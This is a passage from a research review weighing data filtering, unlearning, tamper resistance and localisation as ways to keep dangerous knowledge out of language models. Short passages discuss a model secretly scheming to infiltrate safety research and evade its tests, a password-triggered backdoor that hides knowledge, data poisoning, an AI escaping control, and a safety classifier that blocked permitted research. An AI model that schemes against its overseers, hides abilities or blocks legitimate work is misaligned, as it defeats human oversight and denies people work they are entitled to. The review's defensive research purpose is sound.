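3. Aggressive filtering may work for a while, but it won't hold as models improve.
4. A lasting solution would stop a model from learning the subject later or reasoning about it from a prompt. Nobody knows how to do this, and scaling up known techniques probably won't be enough.
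5. So developers of open-weight models should invest heavily in tamper-resistance research now, because the science looks slow and hard.

He changed his mind about the second premise. In a footnote to *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues had reasoned that if an attacker can connect a model to a search tool, the model probably offers little uplift (extra ability to cause harm), because the attacker could just use the search tool. That was sensible for chatbots, since someone who has a paper doesn't need a model that only reads it and repeats what it says.

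By autumn 2026 O'Brien was running AI agents around the clock to automate his experiments. They helped him enormously, even though he already knew how to code. He concluded that he had paid too much attention to the chatbots of summer 2025 and hadn't thought hard enough about where the technology was going. Unlike a stack of papers, an agent can plan an experiment, notice that it failed and try again. His example comes from software research, where an agent can do nearly every step by itself. It's less clear how much of the lesson applies to biology, where somebody still has to do the laboratory work.

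O'Brien also worried that his presentation of the study had painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering, because he had written it as a defender showing what filtering could do. He now thinks he should have written it as an attacker, and said plainly that filtering stops a model from learning a subject in pretraining but can't secure an open-weight model. He doesn't take back any of the experiments, but he now gives more weight to problems that were already acknowledged at the time. The 2025 paper reported that none of its defences survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt, and the article that accompanied it called for tamper-resistant methods that would stop a model from reasoning about a dangerous subject.

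O'Brien has not given up on knowledge shaping. He complains that open-weight developers are only now starting to invest in filtering, which he calls the simplest approach, and that they have neglected the harder science. He wouldn't mind the late start if he thought filtering was useless. He now ranks filtering lower than he did and tamper resistance higher. He also thinks open-weight models help attackers more than he used to believe, so the whole problem probably matters more to him than it did in 2025. At least one commenter had moved the other way, from pessimism about filtering to greater optimism.

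Another commenter asked which companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, since open-weight developers had published so little about it. A third thought that companies advertising their filtering tended not to release models that mattered. O'Brien gave the example of Moonshot, the Chinese company in the Reuters story. Baptista reported that Moonshot had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same story, Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the tasks it used for reinforcement learning. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81%, which was less than the 90.5% for a version without these measures but more than Moonshot's previous model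 scored.

This is good evidence that a headline can report curbed abilities when the result is weak, but weaker evidence that companies think filtering solves the problem. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would extend the absolute limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks. That goal concerns marginal risk, and a model can meet it while remaining very good at hacking. Cybersecurity is also an awkward test of filtering in general, because a company that wants to sell a good programming model can't remove much of what a hacker needs to know.

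It is harder for O'Brien to explain why anyone should expect the new science to succeed, given how badly earlier attempts at tamper resistance have gone. He says himself that it seems really hard. In 80,000 Hours' terms, he is recommending work with high importance and low tractability. The difficulty is a reason to start early, but also to expect less from each extra researcher. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, do suggest some approaches that are more than variations on the old methods. Developers could run tamper-resistance training for much longer, or during pretraining. They could train against a wider range of attacks, since most past efforts prepared for only a narrow class. Or researchers could study models that never learned a subject, find out what ignorance looks like inside a network, and try to produce the same state in a model that did learn it. That project needs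 models trained on filtered data, so money spent on filtering research would help with it too.

### Where the cases conflict

Supporters of filtering and supporters of removal disagree about whether it is easier to catch dangerous text before training or to find the knowledge in the model afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues treat a filter's mistakes as fixable with better engineering. Roger doubts this, because a large model might infer the missing facts from the remaining text unless the developer filtered out so much that the model got worse at related subjects. He adds that a developer has to get the filter right on the first attempt, since experiments on small models only imperfectly predict results on large ones. Rathi and Radford think removal is extremely hard, while Roger thinks it is possible but unsolved.

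The case for filtering is stronger so far. People have built filters that work on small models, while the removal methods Deeb and Roger tried all failed their test. But those small models are far smaller than the ones people worry about, so Roger's objection still stands. A removal method that passed the same test on knowledge from pretraining would be a good reason to change the order of priority.

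Roger disagrees with O'Brien (2026) about whether a defender can hold off a well-equipped attacker who has the model's weights. Roger's case for removal depends on the defender failing, because his test assumes that fine-tuning will bring out any fact still in the model. If tamper resistance worked very well, a developer could make a model that recited dangerous facts to anyone who typed a secret password, but seemed ignorant under every other prompt and every attempt at fine-tuning. The test would miss those facts even though they were still in the weights, so Roger would need a new way to check for removal if O'Brien's programme succeeded.

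O'Brien and Roger probably disagree less than it seems. Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, write that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so the most a developer can hope for is to make the process sufficiently onerous. That is hard to reconcile with a literal demand for a robust solution. If O'Brien means a defence that takes more resources to undo than most attackers have, Roger's "hopeless" applies only to attackers with decent resources, and the question becomes how many of those there are. The two also have different situations in mind. A developer who wants to control its own hosted AI can keep outsiders away from the weights, so removal could be valuable there even if Roger is right about fine-tuning. O'Brien is writing about models that anyone can download, which lack that protection.

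The remaining disagreement, between O'Brien's two positions, is about how much a model's ignorance matters once the attacker can supply the information. In 2025 he thought a filtered model's ability to read the right papers wasn't a serious flaw, because someone who had those papers gained little from the model anyway. That ability is a serious flaw if the model can also do the work.

A filtered model might, however, read the papers and still make poor use of them. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than other people at finding answers in their own field, and that the same may be true of language models, but they know of no direct test on large ones. *Deep Ignorance* tested a much easier task, answering multiple-choice questions with the relevant abstract already in the prompt. A better experiment would give a filtered model and an unfiltered one the same search tool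 and a long, realistic task in a harmless proxy domain. If the filtered model did much worse, filtering would deserve much of the priority that O'Brien has taken away from it.

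## The case for ranking all of it low

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained early in 2026 why the company had decided against data filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have led to more progress, but he expected that success would mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists. Anthropic preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs.

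Few critics of filtering work at a company that could afford to try it on large models, so Wei's statement deserves more attention than most. He objects that the knowledge is too useful to lose and that hosted models can be protected in better ways. Other sceptics think that unlearning has no purpose, that none of these methods would restrain a superintelligent system, or that the people working on them could be doing something better.

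### Dual use

*Critique of machine unlearning*, a forum essay, argues that dangerous abilities are almost always useful too. A model that writes secure code probably has to understand how attackers break into software. A model that can choose the right drug for a patient also knows enough to choose a harmful one. Even following instructions accurately is dual-use, because a model that reliably does what people ask will do it for anyone. If that is right, developers can't remove a dangerous ability without also losing the useful one.

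Barez and colleagues explain why removing an ability is harder than deleting data. A fact is fairly self-contained, but an ability combines many pieces of knowledge, often from different subjects, and each piece may be harmless. The effect of a particular document is the easiest to remove because the document can be identified. General knowledge spread over many documents is harder to remove, and knowledge whose danger depends on who is asking is harder still. For example, a security team needs the details of a software flaw as much as an attacker does. The hardest cases are abilities that grow out of basic skills like reading and reasoning, where nobody can say which training examples are responsible. Barez and colleagues therefore call privacy, where the documents are known, the most viable application of unlearning.

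They also suggest that removal could make a model less safe. A model that no longer understands security flaws might miss them in new situations or create them by accident. They don't measure how often this happens.

There is better evidence that unlearning damages harmless knowledge. Researchers usually check for damage with fixed benchmarks, which tend to show very little. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) reports a search for losses that those benchmarks miss. It found gaps in harmless topics that shared keywords with the removed material and in unrelated topics.

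Supporters of filtering can answer that in *Deep Ignorance*, filtering lowered scores on a test of hazardous biology nearly to the level of random guessing, with little effect on a standard biology exam. One of the study's researchers says that replacing the removed documents with extra general biology prevented most of the collateral damage. Rathi and Radford found that removing individual tokens reduces an unwanted ability as much as removing whole documents does, with less damage to the abilities a developer wants to keep.

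This answers the objection for a student, but maybe not for a scientist. The exam was multiple-choice and roughly at college level, so a model could pass it and still be little use to someone developing a vaccine. It is also the kind of fixed benchmark that failed to detect the damage from unlearning. Nobody has shown that filtering leaves similar gaps, but a college exam wouldn't reveal them if they existed.

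Wei and the *Deep Ignorance* team were also trying to meet different standards. According to a commenter on Wei's statement, Anthropic had already filtered some weapons-related text from Claude Opus 4's training data. It hoped to keep the model below the level of danger at which company policy requires stronger safeguards, but couldn't show conclusively that it had. The commenter added that Anthropic wanted later models to stay below that level even with search tools, which is a very low limit for a frontier model. A filter could remove a lot of knowledge without keeping a model below it.

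Wei published no numbers. The *Deep Ignorance* researcher asked how much neighbouring knowledge the models had lost, whether Anthropic had used a simple keyword list or something better, and whether it had run all these experiments or partly extrapolated from simpler ones. Another reader pointed out that several of Wei's key claims were predictions. Anthropic's published work from 2025 had also given a more favourable impression of filtering. In it, a small classifier that scanned the pretraining text scored 0.94 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 means catching every harmful document and flagging nothing else. If later filters were as good, the problem was more likely that models could learn much of the same ability from the remaining text than that the filters missed dangerous text. Wei's statement is decent evidence that filtering is hard at the frontier, but it gives little indication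 of how hard it is.

Dual use is a problem for filtering, unlearning and tamper-resistant training, because in each case the developer has to decide what the model shouldn't know. It is less of a problem for knowledge localisation, which lets the developer keep the knowledge and switch it on for trusted users. Anthropic's example is a vetted biosecurity lab that needs a model able to discuss advanced virology. Developers can do something similar with filtering. The *Deep Ignorance* researcher suggested releasing a filtered model to the public and training a copy on the removed material for registered biologists. He guessed that the public version would be enough for more than 99% of users. Neither approach helps if a dangerous ability can't be separated from general knowledge, which Anthropic admits may be true of some abilities.

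The arrangement works best when a small group of specialists needs the knowledge and the danger comes from everyone else. That may be roughly true of virology, but it isn't true of cybersecurity. Moonshot's filtering only modestly reduced its model's hacking ability, but the company had good reasons not to filter more heavily. InternetUA reports that it wanted to preserve general programming skill and thinks open-weight models can help more organisations check their own software. The dual-use objection is strong for hacking, weaker for narrow parts of biology, and weakest for subjects that hardly any user needs.

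### Whether unlearning has a use

Anyone who can say what a model should forget could, in principle, have left it out of the training data. One forum commenter called this unlearning's "use case" problem and wondered why developers wouldn't filter more carefully from the start. Unlearning seems to make sense only when a developer discovers after training that some of a model's knowledge is dangerous and has to fix it before release.

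Developers often can't predict which text will produce which ability. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that a filter has to find nearly all the text behind an ability, and that missing some can mean another expensive pretraining run. Unlearning can start from harmful behaviour that someone has observed, and it often doesn't need a complete list of examples. Developers therefore need a way to fix models after pretraining, but unlearning may not provide one.

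*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* is a personal essay by an unlearning researcher who came to doubt that the field's goal makes sense. The author's team trained one model on both wanted and unwanted material and a second model, the "oracle", only on the wanted material. They then trained two students to copy the oracle's outputs, one starting from the first model's parameters and the other from random ones. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like the oracle. But when the team fine-tuned them on the unwanted material, the student that started from the first model's parameters quickly recovered the unwanted ability, while the other learned it about as slowly as the oracle did.

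The essay concludes from this that removing an ability robustly means rebuilding the parts of the network that support it, which must take substantial compute. The search for a robust method that takes little compute may therefore be misguided. This is a serious objection because unlearning was supposed to save the compute needed for retraining. But it isn't a proof, because the experiment didn't test every possible method, and the author admits to having no formal argument that unlearned models must be easy to restore.

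The essay does describe one promising use for unlearning. Developers often save money through distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a large one. If they first apply unlearning to the large model, a small model that starts from random parameters can learn to imitate its behaviour without acquiring the knowledge still hidden in it. Since developers distil models anyway, the extra cost might be modest.

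Fabien Roger wasn't sure that distilling an unlearned model differed much from filtering. He suspected that a model unlearned with RMU produces noise when a text looks harmful and otherwise behaves normally. If so, distilling it would be like filtering data with a classifier built into the teacher. He was only about 60% confident in this.

The team replied with the example of a developer who wants to hide the fact that a company has a data centre in one city, and so deletes every sentence that mentions it. A harmless sentence about the company's data centre in another city stays in the text. Where that sentence names the city, a teacher model trained on both facts will give both cities a high probability, so a student trained to copy those probabilities learns the hidden fact anyway. Filtering the text doesn't prevent this unless the developer also removes the fact from the teacher. Removing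 it is a real use for unlearning, though a much narrower one than its supporters once hoped for.

It may also take a lot of computing power. The team tried partly scrambling an unlearned model's parameters and then repairing the model by distillation, which should take less computing power than starting from random parameters. Getting about half the robustness this way took about 30% of the computing power of training from scratch, which Roger called "brutally expensive". The team thought that large laboratories probably had more efficient ways to distil.

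A developer who knows in advance which subjects to separate has little reason to choose unlearning over localisation. Supporters also say that unlearning could produce several versions of a model from one training run, but localisation does this too, and Anthropic found that localisation resisted retraining about as well as filtering did.

Some of this disagreement is about what "unlearning" means. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve the term for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, leaving a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. They would use other names for teaching a model to refuse and for suppressing a subject. Unlearning in their sense has an obvious use in deletion requests, as *Critique of machine unlearning* also accepts, but much of what safety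 researchers call unlearning wouldn't count.

The missing use case is no argument against filtering, and even makes it look better. Filtering matters most when an attacker can retrain the model. On a hosted model that outsiders can't fine-tune, suppression that takes little effort may be good enough, but the developer then has to weigh it against every other way to protect the model.

### Better protection for hosted models

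Wei's other objection is that classifiers work better. He says they give a high level of protection, work across many kinds of threat, and are easy to update when someone finds a new jailbreak. An improved data filter takes effect only at the next pretraining run. Account checks can also distinguish a virologist from a stranger, which a data filter can't do.

A commenter on Wei's statement made a stronger version of the objection, arguing that even a perfect filter, which removes all the dangerous knowledge and nothing else, would add nothing. An AI agent with a search tool could still look the information up. To prevent that, the developer would have to train the agent not to use the information, or monitor it and step in. If either of those worked, it would also work on a model that had the knowledge from the start.

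This argument wrongly treats the other safeguards as perfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifiers miss 1 dangerous request in 100, and that filtering makes 9 out of 10 of the missed requests fail. Then only 1 dangerous request in 1,000 succeeds, and filtering has cut the remaining risk by a factor of ten. That calculation assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, and they may not. Someone who has got past the classifiers can probably also get the model to search for the missing information. If the model uses the results well, filtering adds almost no protection. Wei says that Anthropic also tried filtering this kind of material, but that it didn't provide enough assurance.

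Classifiers have drawbacks too. Anthropic admits that it is hard to make classifiers and refusals robust without harming the model's performance on harmless requests. O'Brien ran into this in his own safety research when the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable flagged his attempts to make training runs more efficient. He had to fall back on a weaker model and didn't yet know how much that would slow him down. Siddiqui and colleagues add that such safeguards can make a system noticeably slower. However, a developer can correct an overcautious classifier within days, which is easier than restoring virology to a filtered model for a scientist who needs it.

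Wei's ranking therefore seems right for hosted models. Classifiers and access checks should come first, and developers should add filtering only if the extra layer is justified. Wei concedes that filtering has an advantage if someone steals the weights, because the stolen model would still lack the filtered knowledge even though the thief could run it without the classifiers.

His comparison doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose users can remove the classifiers. Siddiqui and colleagues think controlling the training data is the most robust defence those models have. For harm that comes from combining harmless knowledge, however, they prefer safeguards around the model, which leaves a gap because open-weight models can cause that harm too.

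### Superintelligence

People who worry mainly about AI systems far more capable than any human can accept that filtering works today and still give it low priority. A superintelligent system could probably work out whatever its developers had withheld, so safety would depend on its goals. One participant in the discussion of Wei's statement noted that people invented every existing dangerous technology without instructions. A sufficiently intelligent model could do the same, and it would then have to choose not to help. On this view, a year of work on alignment is worth much more than one on filters.

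Roger concedes this point about radically superintelligent systems. Better tamper resistance wouldn't help either, because such a system wouldn't need an outsider to restore the knowledge. This objection therefore applies to all four methods, but only for someone who thinks most of the risk comes from such systems. It has little force for someone worried about what an amateur could do with next year's open-weight models.

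Siddiqui and colleagues reject the related view that a well-aligned model needs no separate limits on what it can do. They argue that alignment depends on context, which people exploit by presenting a dangerous request as an educational one, so developers also need hard limits. Their argument is good for cases where a person tricks a well-aligned model, but poor for a superintelligent system with goals of its own, which could overcome limits on its knowledge.

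A better answer, from Roger, is that removal could still help in the dangerous period before such systems arrive. One commenter on *Deep Ignorance* suggested leaving out all text about programming and hacking. The commenter didn't expect this to contain a superintelligence, but hoped it would give people more time to stop a less capable system from escaping. The commenter saw no realistic way to get developers to agree, since programming is one of the main things customers pay for.

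Some material is easier to leave out than biology. *Bitter Lessons* imagines a model with a secret plan to infiltrate safety research. The model can do less damage if its training data doesn't reveal where researchers hold their discussions or what their tests look like. O'Brien similarly worries about future models training on detailed accounts of past AI incidents. Even Wei wouldn't rule out filtering papers on AI control, the study of how to use an AI safely when it might be working against its developers. He reasons that they have little of the dual-use value that makes biology so hard to remove.

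Someone who worries about misaligned AI might therefore have a better reason to filter than someone who worries about bioweapons, at least until systems can reconstruct the missing research. Hardly any customer would notice if a model had never read about the tests researchers use to catch it misbehaving. But this is an argument for excluding a short list of documents, and it gives little support to the much larger effort to make a model ignorant of virology.

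### What else the same people could do

Researchers could also work on evaluations or oversight instead, which respondents to the 2025 expert survey rated far above anything in knowledge shaping. *Critique of machine unlearning* urges people in the field to ask what the best outcome of their work would be. The author has no complaint about work that would delete private data, but thinks people trying to remove dangerous abilities should look much harder at dual use. Barez and colleagues recommend that future research find cases where unlearning can delete data, and develop other approaches to controlling what models can do. A funder could reasonably take that as advice to stop paying for unlearning meant to remove weapons knowledge.

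However, a funder needs to know what one more person would add, which can differ a lot from the value of the whole field. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a 1% increase in staff does twice as much good in oversight as in filtering research, but that 400 people work on oversight and 50 on filtering. One more person is a 0.25% increase in oversight and a 2% increase in filtering. That person would do four times as much good in filtering as in oversight, even though oversight is the more important field. Nobody has reliable figures for either, so opportunity cost can't settle the ranking by itself.

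People can't switch fields freely either. Someone who knows how to train language models from scratch may be excellent at building filters but only average at evaluation. Moving to evaluation is easier for people who invent unlearning methods, because their own field has too few rigorous tests.

Filtering may not take much of a company's effort away from other work. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity text from the training data for its open-weight model by reusing a filter it already had. This suggests that OpenAI ranks filtering higher than Wei does. But it doesn't show that the filter achieved much, and O'Brien said in 2025 that OpenAI's negative results were hard to reconcile with the positive ones from his team and Anthropic.

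The argument that effort would be better spent elsewhere is strongest against unlearning, which already has a large literature and few robust results. It also applies to filtering for hosted models, where classifiers can serve much of the same purpose. It is weakest against filtering for open-weight models, where oversight isn't an option. Evaluations are still useful for these models, but mainly before release. They can show that a model is too dangerous to publish, but a developer who still wants to publish it then needs a way to make it less dangerous.

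## Whether filtering works better or worse on larger models

Researchers can afford to test filters on small models, but the models people worry about are large. When a filter works on a model with a billion parameters, researchers still have to guess whether it would work better or worse on a model hundreds of times larger, and either is plausible.

Larger models fall further behind in the filtered subject. Roland and colleagues suggest this is because a small model gets better at predicting virology papers mostly by learning how English and scientific prose work, which it can learn from any text. A large model has already learned most of that, so more of its further improvement has to come from the virology itself, which filtering removes.

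The other guess is that larger models learn so efficiently that the few documents a filter misses will be enough to teach them what it was meant to remove. The forum essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues that a sufficiently capable model will learn dangerous information from text wrongly labelled as safe whenever that information helps it predict the text. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents in 2019, is a mild precedent. Rathi and Radford recall that it picked up basic French from scraps of the language in some of those documents. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which need fewer examples, require more extensive filtering.

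Both guesses could be right, because a large model might lose more than a small one when the filter is nearly perfect, but less when the filter lets a lot of the targeted data through.

### Compute slowdown

Raw loss is an awkward way to compare models of different sizes, because a small reduction in loss is cheap for a weak model and expensive for a strong one. Researchers therefore convert the difference into compute. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute C reaches some loss on medical text. Let C′ be the compute at which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss. Then

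slowdown = C / C′

A slowdown of 100 means the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the compute.

Loss usually falls with compute along a power law, so it's possible to work out when the slowdown will grow. Write the unfiltered model's loss as A × C^(−a) and the filtered model's as B × C^(−b). Setting the unfiltered loss at C′ equal to the filtered loss at C gives

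slowdown = (B/A)^(1/a) × C^(1 − b/a)

This grows with C whenever b is smaller than a, meaning the filtered models improve more slowly in the subject as compute increases.

In this example with invented numbers, C is training compute in units of 10¹⁸ operations, an unfiltered model's loss is 4C^−0.05, and a filtered model's loss is 4C^−0.025. A filtered model trained with 100 units has a loss of 3.57, which an unfiltered model reaches with 10 units, so the slowdown is 10. A filtered model trained with 10,000 units has a loss of 3.18, which an unfiltered model reaches with 100 units, so the slowdown is 100.

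As model size increased, the slowdown from filtering rose tenfold, but the filtered model also got better at medicine, with its loss falling from 3.57 to 3.18. Roland and colleagues caution that larger filtered models fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size, but are still better in absolute terms at the removed subjects than smaller filtered models. A developer who wants to keep a model below a fixed level of danger should look at its absolute performance. The slowdown matters more to someone asking how far filtering sets a model back compared with not filtering.

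### Filtering tokens instead of documents

The largest reported slowdown comes from Rathi and Radford's experiment in filtering medical content. They filtered individual tokens for some models and whole documents for others.

The researchers labelled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They identified about 600 medical features in an existing model, marked the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the marks to neighbouring tokens so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count as medical. Labelling all the training text this way would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier, which had an F1 score of 0.894 on web text.

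They filtered in two ways. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no training signal from having to predict them. The training loss becomes

L = −Σ mₜ log pₜ

where mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In token removal they also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it.

They trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, each on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which is about the most efficient ratio for a fixed amount of compute. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. For the largest model, document filtering produced a slowdown of around 30-fold, and token removal produced one of more than 7,000-fold. Token filtering also continued to preserve biology knowledge better than document filtering when they varied the share of tokens discarded from 3% to 50%.

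The 7,000 is probably best read as "thousands", because the exact figure seems to depend on extending the curve below 61 million parameters, the smallest size in the series. The amount of text grew in step with the number of parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size, and the 1.8-billion-parameter run used about (1,816/61)² ≈ 890 times as much as the 61-million-parameter run. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore matches the filtered model with an unfiltered one smaller than any in the series.

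Rathi and Radford point out that loss on medical text also makes loss masking look more effective than it is, because masking directly stops the model from training on those predictions, so they gave their largest models other tests. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance. On health questions that people commonly search for, another AI model judged the token-filtered models' answers to be at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering worsened these answers much less. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and didn't noticeably change scores in other subjects.

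### Other evidence that the gap grows

Roland and colleagues found the same trend when they filtered documents about cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language out of the training data but kept those about virology. They tested seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

Maiwald and colleagues found the same effect in protein language models, which predict missing parts of protein sequences. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. When tested on predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. The loss was uneven across viruses. In the largest model, most of the lost ability to predict viral sequences was in the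 family that includes HIV, which the unfiltered models predicted best. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at each size, so any single comparison could be partly due to chance.

A result from Glarou and Jaggi is less encouraging for document filtering. They measured how much worse filtered models were at predicting the correct answers to medical questions. With document filtering, the extra loss showed no trend as model size increased. It was 1.39 at 113 million parameters, then 1.24, 1.37 and 1.27 at successively larger sizes up to about a billion. With token filtering, it rose from 2.39 to 3.04, but they also filtered more heavily at the largest size.

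This is consistent with the slowdown results. Each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, so a constant gap in loss takes more and more compute to close. Whether document filtering "gets more effective with scale" therefore depends on the measure. The compute slowdown grew with model size, but in these experiments filtering didn't remove more medical knowledge from larger models.

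### What happens to the text a filter misses

Maiwald and colleagues could look up which proteins were viral in a database, but a developer filtering the internet has to rely on a classifier, which makes mistakes. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

A filter that catches 98% of hazardous text can still let a lot through. In a made-up example, one token in 10,000 is hazardous. A training set of 36 billion tokens, about the size of Rathi and Radford's largest, would then contain 3.6 million hazardous tokens, and 72,000 would get past the filter. With a training set of 15 trillion tokens, 30 million would get past. A larger model trained on the second set would be exposed to the same proportion of hazardous text but over 400 times as much of it.

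Whether this matters depends on whether models respond to the proportion of hazardous text in their training data or to the total amount. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. The number of documents needed stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of hazardous knowledge, filters have to keep improving to provide the same protection. The analogy is loose, though, because poisoned documents usually train a model to do one simple thing, and learning a technical field takes much more training.

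Rathi and Radford tested label noise by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random and training models of up to 521 million parameters on the result. Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, though further errors made less difference when the rate was already high.

They suggest compensating for a poor classifier by setting it to discard more text. This removes nearly all of the medical text along with a good deal of harmless material, and they found that larger models could learn most of the harmless subjects from what was left. But the more aggressive filters also made the models worse in every area.

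Classifying tokens instead of documents also helps. Rathi and Radford used labels from a deliberately weak classifier to train a stronger one, which outperformed the weak classifier when classifying tokens but did worse than it when classifying documents. The improvement at the token level could be valuable in subjects where good labels are scarce, although they expect labelling to get harder as models grow, because it will be harder to find a labeller much more capable than the model being trained.

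Two findings count against the view that a few missed documents will undo a filter. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, yet the slowdown still grew with model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more examples to relearn viral proteins, the opposite of what they had expected. The larger models improved more with each step of fine-tuning, but they had much more to catch up on.

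Both results come from models of 3 billion parameters or fewer. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could be U-shaped, with filtering working better up to some size and worse beyond it. They call for tests on models larger than 7 billion parameters.

### Containing the mistakes

Knowledge localisation is another way to deal with label noise, because even when a classifier misses a hazardous document, the model can store most of what it learns from that document in parameters that the developer later deletes. In Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking, text confidently labelled hazardous updates only these reserved parameters, while text with an uncertain label can update any parameter in the model.

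The method protects against mislabelling because unlabelled biology articles still mainly change the reserved parameters. Those parameters already encode some biology from the labelled articles, and training changes parameters most where a change would most improve the prediction. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly different texts changed different parameters. Even without masking, text on the forbidden subject mostly changed the reserved set.

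They measured how well this worked by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then trying to delete the Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. They call the ratio leakage:

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

With ordinary filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, whereas one would expect it to rise if larger models learned more from each filtering mistake. But these models are tiny, and Spanish is much easier to separate from English than weapons biology is from ordinary biology.

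In a more realistic test, they tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared masking with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general ability, masking left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did. It also preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. But masking made the model learn everything else more slowly, so a commenter on the forum essay expected leading developers to choose filtering.

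Roland and colleagues tested the idea on larger models, with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. When a model trained on virology text, the virology module always learned from it, but the general parameters did so only some of the time. From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the models with deleted modules stayed close to the filtered models, and both fell further behind the unfiltered models as size increased.

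The modules did better than filtering when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training text of an 800-million-parameter model, then found the point in an ordinary model's training at which it had the same loss on the forbidden subjects. With filtering, that point was 85% of the way through training, which is hardly any protection. With the modules deleted, it was 60%. These figures aren't comparable with Rathi and Radford's slowdown of 7,000, because Rathi and Radford compared their models with much smaller unfiltered ones, whereas Roland and colleagues used earlier stages of a single training run.

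Both tests of missing labels are limited because the researchers hid labels at random, so the labelled examples were typical of the unlabelled ones. Real classifiers make systematic mistakes. They may miss text in an unusual language or a technique described without the usual vocabulary, and the reserved parameters may have learned nothing that would lead them to absorb what the model learns from such text. Roland and colleagues list as an open question whether localisation holds up against systematic errors. If it does, that would be a strong reason to prefer it to filtering for the largest models.

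### Why Anthropic and OpenAI got different results

Two AI companies have published experiments with real weapons-related text, and they appear to disagree.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe Anthropic's attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained matched pairs of models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and tested them with multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. The unfiltered model got 33.7% right and the filtered model 30.8%. Random guessing would get 25%, so the filter removed

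(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

of the model's advantage over guessing. General knowledge, programming, and ordinary chemistry and biology didn't suffer significantly.

The drop of 2.9 points is a real effect, since the uncertainty on each score is about 0.4 points, but the model knew very little to begin with. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized. The result is little evidence about a model that would answer 80% of the questions correctly.

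Another of their filters failed. It added a second check by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model that had recognised hazardous text best in preliminary tests. Models trained on text that passed both checks did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that the preliminary tests were misleading because they used AI-written documents, which may not resemble text on the internet. A developer who tested only how well each filter recognised hazardous text, without training a model on the filtered text, would have picked the wrong filter.

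Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's weapons filters for gpt-oss and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model that had similar scores on general tests but no such cut in its biology data. After training both models not to refuse, they expected o4-mini to do better on biology. It didn't, and they concluded that filtering had produced no easy gains.

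Size may partly explain this, since gpt-oss has about 120 billion parameters, far more than any model in the academic experiments. But there are simpler explanations.

Both models in the comparison had probably been trained on filtered data. Rathi and Radford cite OpenAI's documentation for o4-mini as an example of a leading company filtering training data for safety. If o4-mini's data went through similar weapons filters, the experiment tested only the effect of halving the biology datasets. Halving a large dataset is also much milder than removing it, because a model learns less from the second half than from the first. The studies that report large effects from filtering did not leave half the material in.

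The two models were also separate products rather than a matched pair, so other differences in training could have hidden a modest loss of biology knowledge. Both had extensive training in reasoning, which may have let them work out answers that a simpler model would need to have memorized.

Wallace and colleagues mention a more hopeful reading of the same result. If halving the biology text made little difference, giving the model more of it may not quickly help an attacker much either.

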